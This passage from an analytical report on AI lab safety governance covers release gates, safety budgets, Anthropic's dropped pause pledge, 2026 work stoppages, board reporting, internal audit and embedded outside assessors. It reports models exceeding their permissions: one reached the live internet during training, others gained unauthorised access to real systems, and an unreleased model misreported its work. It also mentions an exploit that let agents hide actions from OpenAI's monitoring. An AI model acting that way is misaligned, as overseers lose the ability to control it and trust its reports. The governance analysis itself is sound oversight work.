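| Who reviews the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts | Governance body |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Governance body |
| Who else must agree | Nobody | Board and Trust, if comparison with competitors plays a major role | Unclear |
| Who can reverse the decision | Board | Board, under its general powers | Unclear |

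### What a gate does to the budget

If a launch would earn $40 million a week, a six-week safety review costs the lab $240 million. Spending another $60 million on review staff and compute would save $120 million of that if it halved the review time.

Once safety staff have authority over releases, headquarters can compare the return on safety spending with the return on a product. Product managers also have a reason to argue for a larger safety budget because they need the safety team's cooperation, as Rajan and colleagues' model would predict.

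The return depends on how much a delay costs. If customers would spend half of the $120 million later anyway, the extra capacity only breaks even. If it speeds up four launches a year, it could save $480 million.

However, this is a return on faster clearance, and a lab can get faster clearance without better judgement. It could also halve the wait by dropping half the tests, which would cost nothing and save the same $120 million. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause $15 billion of harm, and the current review would catch 60% of such flaws:

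| Change | Cost | Delay cost saved | Share of flaws caught | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewers, same tests | $60 million | $120 million | 60% | None |
| Half the tests | None | $120 million | 40% | $150 million more |
| Deeper tests, same six weeks | $60 million | None | 80% | $150 million less |

Deeper tests have the highest net benefit here, at $90 million, compared with $60 million for more reviewers. But a finance chief who looks only at the cost of delay would rank deeper tests last and dropping tests first. A lab can reduce this problem by letting product divisions pay for extra review capacity while the head of safety decides which tests a model must pass.

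Giving safety staff authority over releases also does little to support alignment research on future models, because that research does not speed up release reviews. If leaders respond to complaints about slow reviews by moving researchers onto them, the safety budget can grow while long-term research shrinks.

By August 2026, OpenAI had stopped research jobs that did not meet new security rules. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Mia Glaese, the company's vice-president of research and safety, said staff had to bring training runs up to the requirements, and however long this took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". This gave researchers who wanted to resume their experiments a strong reason to help with security.

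### The GPT-4 approvals

A reviewer's formal authority means little if a product can launch without the review. In a 2025 book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey described two such gaps involving GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board meant to approve releases. In late 2022, by Hagey's account, Altman told OpenAI's directors that it had approved three contested additions to the model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested the unreleased model in India without the joint board's approval.

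The directors who later tried to remove Altman alleged that he had deceived them about safety protocols, according to Tech Brew. An independent investigation into their allegations produced no written report, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

Neither gap is known to have caused serious harm. But the joint board could not stop a test that nobody had submitted to it, and the directors would not have learned about the missing approvals if Toner had accepted what she was told. A lab can close both gaps fairly easily by having its release system require a signed approval and having the reviewers send a copy directly to the board.

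### Anthropic's pause pledge

A lab can also limit its executives' discretion by promising to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, listed levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. The company pledged to pause if it reached a level before the protections were ready. Version 3 of the policy removed this pledge in February 2026.

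Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one lab paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The lab that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

Whether pausing a release reduces the total risk depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful lab adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and a careless rival adds 3. If the careful lab pauses and the rival's contribution rises to 3.5 points because it gains customers and staff, the total falls from 4 to 3.5. If the rival's contribution rises to 4.5 instead, the pause increases the total risk. Nobody has a good estimate of this effect, and it probably differs between a six-week pause and a two-year one.

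Another of Anthropic's reasons, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that the pledge discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive protections or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The thresholds were also becoming hard to apply. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but said this judgment relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

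The old pledge had an escape clause, though many people understood it as unconditional. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to promise strong protections that it could weaken if rivals did not match them, whereas under the new policy it promises more modest ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

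The new policy still requires delays in two situations, both involving models that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. The first situation would be hard to establish in a close race, and the second requires strong evidence about other companies' safety work. A later revision adds that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks fit.

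Williams and Freund think dropping the pledge to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Pausing would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have helped to solve the collective action problem by prompting others to act. A report in which the company admits to high risk but defends the release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

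They still came to view the new policy more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Their doubt seems reasonable, but they give too little weight to what the pledge did for staff. A researcher who thought the protections were inadequate could previously point to a published promise to stop. She now has to persuade two executives that the danger outweighs the benefits of going ahead, and they may answer that a rival will release something similar.

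She has some new support, since at least 200 employees see the full Risk Report and can object to its reasoning. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also have promised minimum staffing for its public safety goals, or required board approval for models above a certain capability.

### What stopped the work in 2026

Despite these weaker promises, both companies stopped work several times in 2026:

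| When | What the company stopped or delayed | Apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI: research jobs in which models could run code or reach the internet | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Summer | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Its models' unauthorised access to real systems |
| August | OpenAI: work on its Astra model that did not meet new security rules | Internal capability tests |
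| August | OpenAI: two weeks of training on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Hugging Face and the Astra tests |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic: first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | Executive decision, with no particular incident |

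The Hugging Face attack in July probably did more than any internal procedure to cause the early stops. The employee warnings reported by Frenkel and colleagues had not delayed OpenAI's testing. After the attack, OpenAI accepted "significant costs and delays" to its research (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Safety staff appear to have gained real authority over the summer without any published change in their formal authority.

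OpenAI maintains that the attack was not the only reason. The restrictions on Astra support this, since that model had no part in the attack. OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its own tests, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, and it paused Astra work that did not meet the stricter rules. If a model is definitely Critical, OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had made only a preliminary assessment of Astra, so it could continue some of the work. It therefore had the same incentive that Anthropic described to leave the classification open, since confirming it would have required the halt.

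The September stop began when OpenAI's internal monitoring system flagged a model in training that had used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. The system raised the alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The monitoring staff can take credit for the quick response, but senior executives presumably decided on a halt of that scale.

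A rule from August had made it easier for staff to act on such alerts. When monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because the work stops when nobody can tell, even a poorly informed responder has some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research job's model within 35 seconds, preventing further output.

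These rules are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it covers (the compute used to run models), according to Help Net Security. At the $40 million a week in the earlier example, delaying a launch by 11 days would cost about $63 million. If several such stops turn out to be false alarms, product managers will want the system to raise fewer alerts, and the person who sets its sensitivity will have a lot of authority in practice.

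OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, is the best evidence that safety tests can stop a product. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help. But it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest with users about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It also sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models.

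Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, which suggests that safety staff had real influence on it. But the framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or his delegate, and public accounts do not establish who first proposed shelving the model. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company had just disclosed unexpected behaviour by its models on government websites, and that leaders of several AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day.

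Holding the model back may also have cost the company less revenue than it appears. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its permissions, so product managers had their own reasons to delay the release, and the company already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Safety staff's authority would face a harder test if they objected to a model that customers were eager to buy but whose risks fell mainly on other people.

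Amodei announced Anthropic's November delay after a summer full of incidents, though no published rule required it. The delay shows that an executive with formal authority can slow development when he wants to, but it gives little indication of what would happen if safety staff wanted a delay and he did not.

### When the chief executive disagrees

Labs could give the head of safety a binding veto over releases. The main objection is that reviewers who are blamed for accidents but not for delays may block too many releases. Suppose 10 of 100 releases are bad, and a reviewer blocks eight of them but also delays nine good ones by three weeks each. If each week of delay costs $40 million, the unnecessary delays cost $1.08 billion. The veto is worth having if the eight bad releases would have caused more than $135 million of harm each, on average. Help with biological weapons could easily do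 that much harm, but occasional rude answers probably would not, so a veto makes most sense for a short list of severe dangers. The head of safety might also trade approvals for compute or staff, as Scharfstein and Stein's model would predict for anyone who controls something that colleagues need.

A weaker rule avoids some of these problems. The head of safety's refusal stands unless the chief executive overrules it in writing, and the board receives both sets of reasons before the release. NASA came close to this in 2006, when its administrator launched a shuttle over the formal objections of his chief engineer and head of safety. The chief executive keeps formal authority but can no longer ignore a warning, and directors can intervene before the release. The rule works only if the head of safety has enough time and enough access to the model to give reasons that directors will take seriously.

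Even with such a rule, the decision stays inside the company. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release its own potentially dangerous product.

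## Checking that the arrangement works

Helen Toner discovered that OpenAI was missing approvals for GPT-4 only because she asked for proof. Directors can't ask for proof of every statement they hear, and outsiders usually can't do it at all. Anyone who has to judge whether a lab funds safety adequately needs regular evidence that hasn't been filtered by the lab's executives.

### A quarterly report to the board

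A two-page report each quarter could give directors most of what they need:

- the compute that safety staff requested, received and used
- each large request that somebody refused or cut short, with the reason and the name of the person who decided
- how long each release waited for a safety review, and how long the review took
- how many safety staff joined, left or moved to other work
- each release that went ahead against the reviewers' recommendation
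- safety goals that the lab missed, postponed or dropped

Directors need to know how much compute safety staff request, receive and use. If staff ask for 10 units, receive 6 and use 5.8, they could probably do more with a larger allocation. If they ask for 6, receive 6 and use 3, a larger allocation won't help, and the board should find out whether they lack researchers or keep losing their processors to other jobs. Requests are the least reliable of the three figures, because a head of safety who expects a cut will ask for too much. For each large request, staff should name the experiment they would run.

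Long waits and long reviews also need different fixes. If a release takes six weeks to clear and spends five of them in a queue, the lab needs more reviewers, but if the tests themselves take five weeks, more reviewers may make little difference.

The people who compile the report should not be those whose performance it measures. Infrastructure staff can take the compute figures from the job-scheduling software, and personnel staff can supply the turnover figures. The chief executive and the head of safety can add comments but should not be able to change the numbers. The head of safety should also meet the board's safety committee at least once a quarter without other executives present.

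### A steady budget and a failing function

In this invented lab, the safety budget and headcount stay the same all year:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of all compute | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Safety staff | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Safety compute used by jobs that finished | 90% | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Safety staff with at least two years at the lab | 60 | 52 | 41 | 30 |
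| Requests for extra compute refused | 2 of 10 | 5 of 11 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
| Average release review, in working days | 15 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Objections to a release overruled | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |

By the fourth quarter, the safety jobs that finished used 3% of the lab's compute, down from 5.4%. The number of experienced staff had halved, and reviews took a third as long as before. A board that saw only the first two rows would conclude that nothing had changed.

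Refusals fell from five in the second quarter to one in the fourth, but this doesn't show an improvement, because staff made only one request that quarter. They had apparently stopped asking, and had nearly stopped objecting to releases too. The report should therefore always give the number of requests and objections alongside the number that failed.

Each of these changes could have an innocent explanation. Better tools might have shortened the reviews, and experienced staff might have left to start a safety team elsewhere. Directors can't tell from the report alone, but they can use it to decide what to investigate. They could read the file on one refused request, or phone two of the people who left.

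### Internal audit

Someone also has to check that the figures are right. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that labs should give this kind of work to internal auditors, as most listed companies do. Internal auditors are the third line in the three lines model and usually report to the board's audit committee. A team that tests the lab's own models is not internal audit in this sense, even though it is inside the company and people often call its work auditing.

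Schuett expects three main benefits from internal audit. Auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But these studies come from other industries, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors.

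Auditors can check a random sample of decisions instead of all of them. Suppose a lab makes 100 release decisions in a year and skips a required review in 10 of them. An auditor who checks 20 decisions at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one skipped review. If the lab skipped only one review all year, the chance is 20%, so random checks are much better at detecting repeated lapses than single ones. If managers choose the 20 decisions, the audit may miss both kinds.

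Schuett acknowledges that senior management can capture the auditors. For example, auditors may soften their findings if executives decide their pay or next job. The usual protection is for the board to appoint the chief auditor, set the auditors' budget and approve any dismissal. Without this, executives could underfund internal audit as easily as the safety function.

Schuett also warns about friction. Answering an auditor's questions takes safety staff away from testing models. The benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad practices, which may be hard for someone trained in accounting.

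Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, deal with these problems in more detail. They divide possible audits into three levels:

| Level | Example of what auditors check | How soon the findings go out of date | Cost and friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do | Soonest | High |
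| System | Whether monitoring and access controls work in daily use | Later | Medium |
| Governance | Whether release gates, committees and escalation rules work | Latest | Low |

An audit of the safety budget would mostly be at the governance level, so it would be one of the cheaper audits for a lab to start with. An auditor could compare the compute the board allocated with the scheduling records without knowing how to train a model. Judging whether the safety staff had used the compute well would take more expertise.

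To get that expertise, a lab could employ a chief auditor and hire outside specialists for particular jobs. Gomez and colleagues think this mix makes it easier to control who sees sensitive material while keeping some independence. A lab could also let auditors inspect the most secret records only in a locked-down environment or for a limited time. Security is a weaker objection to a budget audit than to a model audit, because a budget auditor needs staffing and compute records but not the model's weights.

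Audits are also hard to time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit may come three releases late. They suggest checking different things at different intervals. For instance, a lab might audit its committees once a year but check every quarter that each release had its review.

### What twelve companies had promised

By the end of 2025, few labs had committed to arrangements of this kind in their published safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total score.

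A score of 0% means the policy does not mention an item, 25% means it covers the item partly and with little detail, and 100% means it has almost no room for improvement. One researcher gave the first scores in three of the areas, and another gave them for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

| | Overall | Governance |
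|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 75% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only two scored above 25% for having a board risk committee. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer.

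The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best policy on every point. The gap between that score and the median is largest in governance, at 55 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because other industries have already worked out how to do governance, whereas much of the science of AI risk doesn't exist yet. If so, most labs could improve fastest in governance.

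The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Several of the twelve are large listed companies, which normally have internal auditors for other purposes, so a zero probably means the safety policy gives those auditors no role. A company can also score well and still break its commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without the usual document containing them.

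The choice of what to count also changes the ranking. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it covered safety research and other evidence as well as the policies. Anthropic's score is for an older version of its policy, from May 2025. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped G42 write its policy, and G42 came third of the twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

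### "Appropriate" resources in the EU code

Measure 8.2 of the EU's Code of Practice is unusual because it deals with resources directly. Companies that sign the code promise that their management body, normally the board, will oversee the resources given to the people who manage severe risks. Those resources include staff, money, compute and access to information, and they must be appropriate to the risks of the company's models.

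The code is more specific about the teams that evaluate models. They should have enough compute to run long tests, run several tests at once and repeat tests, as well as enough staff and engineering support. A director can check this fairly easily by asking which tests the team shortened or dropped last quarter, and why.

The board cannot tell from the word "appropriate" how much safety funding is enough. The methods compared earlier produced safety budgets from $108 million to $2.45 billion for the same hypothetical lab, and its directors could call any of them appropriate. The measure sets no minimum share and provides no method for comparing labs.

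It at least makes the question hard for a board to ignore. Directors who have never seen a figure for safety compute would struggle to show that they had overseen it. This could be awkward even for Anthropic, which does not seem to routinely calculate that figure.

Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets companies choose either an employee or an outside firm to provide the assurance described in Measure 8.1. A board that takes Measure 8.2 seriously could ask that employee or firm to confirm the compute, staffing and refusal figures in the quarterly report.

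### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside testers used to see little more than a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as internal uses of a model that its monitoring doesn't cover. The alternative is to have outside testers work inside the company.

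In an early trial between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary.

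In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Access by agreement with OpenAI |
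| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, without payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

(In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions.)

The access was narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access and can ask Transluce to remove confidential material from the report. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it can report which requests OpenAI declined, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

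Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

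These restrictions matter a great deal for checking what resources safety teams receive. Outsiders learned about the Superalignment team's missing compute mainly because people who knew its work talked to a reporter. Technical records might show that a safety experiment never ran, but a researcher could explain that a manager had refused the processors. Even if a researcher told Apollo this, Apollo may be unable to publish it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

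By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to tell who is right. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

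Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company should not have the final say over what its assessors examine. This criticism is fair for the same reason that an auditor should choose which decisions to check. But a lab has good reasons to screen visitors who could take its secrets to a rival. Letting assessors publish the company's refusals is a sensible compromise, provided they do so and the board's safety committee asks about each one.

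None of the four assessments appears to cover the resources given to safety staff. This would be easy to add, because Apollo already tests specific claims, such as that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. A lab could add the claim that its safety staff received the compute the board approved, and assessors with access to the scheduling records could test it in a few days.

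### Accords, laws and reviews

The White House accord of September 2026 goes further than the pilot in one respect, because it covers six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers. Each company promises to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
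- "empower an internal team" to make sure the controls work
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent board committee receive reports from all of them and see that problems are fixed

If the companies keep these promises, most of the signatories in Stelling and colleagues' study should score better on governance. But the accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, creates no common auditor or testing method. A company could satisfy the third layer with a six-week visit by researchers it had approved. None of the four layers mentions money, staff or compute, although an internal team could hardly be empowered without them.

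ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of how it meets the accord. Tying the assessments to the accord gives the company a reason to continue them after public interest in the Hugging Face attack fades.

The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2024, introduced a review about once a year in which outsiders check whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers could confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer had overseen resources, as the policy requires, but they would not judge whether those resources were sufficient.

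State laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. These developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and pass those reports to directors at least once a quarter. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Illinois appears to go further by requiring outside audits. But if a company's framework doesn't mention the safety budget, an auditor who checks the company against that framework would not assess the budget.

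California's law may encourage companies to leave specific commitments out of their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. A lab that promises safety staff 6% of its compute would clearly break that promise by giving them less, while one that promises "appropriate resources" could argue that it had kept its word. The fine is also small for a large developer, since Anthropic earned $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

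In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case goes ahead, the state could seek internal budgets and messages that no assessor has seen. Attorneys general also have influence over the company through commitments it made to them during its restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition, argues that these commitments cover decisions about how to test and supervise new models, and that OpenAI's nonprofit parent is accountable for those decisions.

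| Check | What the checkers can see | Are safety resources in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Selected models, records and staff | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's procedural reviews | Whether the company followed its policy | Whether someone oversaw them, not whether they were enough |
| White House accord | Whatever the company and its auditor agree | Not mentioned |
| California and New York laws | Published frameworks and incident reports | Only if the framework covers them |
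| A state lawsuit | Documents that a court orders the company to produce | Possibly |

An outsider who wants to know about resources therefore has to combine these sources with published figures, such as Anthropic's 6%, and accounts from former staff. A board has no excuse for relying on these alone, since it can ask for all the records in the quarterly report.

### Trust in executives

Toner thinks that safeguards inside a company cannot depend on trusting the people who run it. In May 2024, she and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, argued in *The Economist* that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. She also said in a podcast interview that month that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

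OpenAI's later board disputed her account of why the earlier directors had dismissed Altman. It said an outside law firm had found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. The firm's investigation left no written report.

Her argument holds even if executives are honest. A chief executive who sincerely believes a model is safe will tend to pass on evidence that supports this view, and will probably notice less of the evidence against it. Directors who hear only from the chief executive would make the same mistake.

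Defenders of self-governance can reply that outside checks depend on trust too. OpenAI's assessors see what OpenAI chooses to show them, and regulators mostly read documents that companies write. Nobody outside the lab could have responded within minutes when one of OpenAI's models reached the internet in September 2026. Anthropic's November delay was also an executive's decision, which no outside rule required. Heavy scrutiny can also make people less candid. If every internal warning might appear in a lawsuit, staff may write fewer of them down, and a board that relies on written records would know less.

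This is a strong case against replacing internal safeguards with outside ones, and a good reason to protect staff who put warnings in writing. It is a much weaker reason to leave directors without their own evidence. Executives also change jobs, so a board that trusts one head of safety may have to deal with a successor it hardly knows. Sending the compute records straight to the board every quarter would do very little harm to an executive who has funded safety properly.
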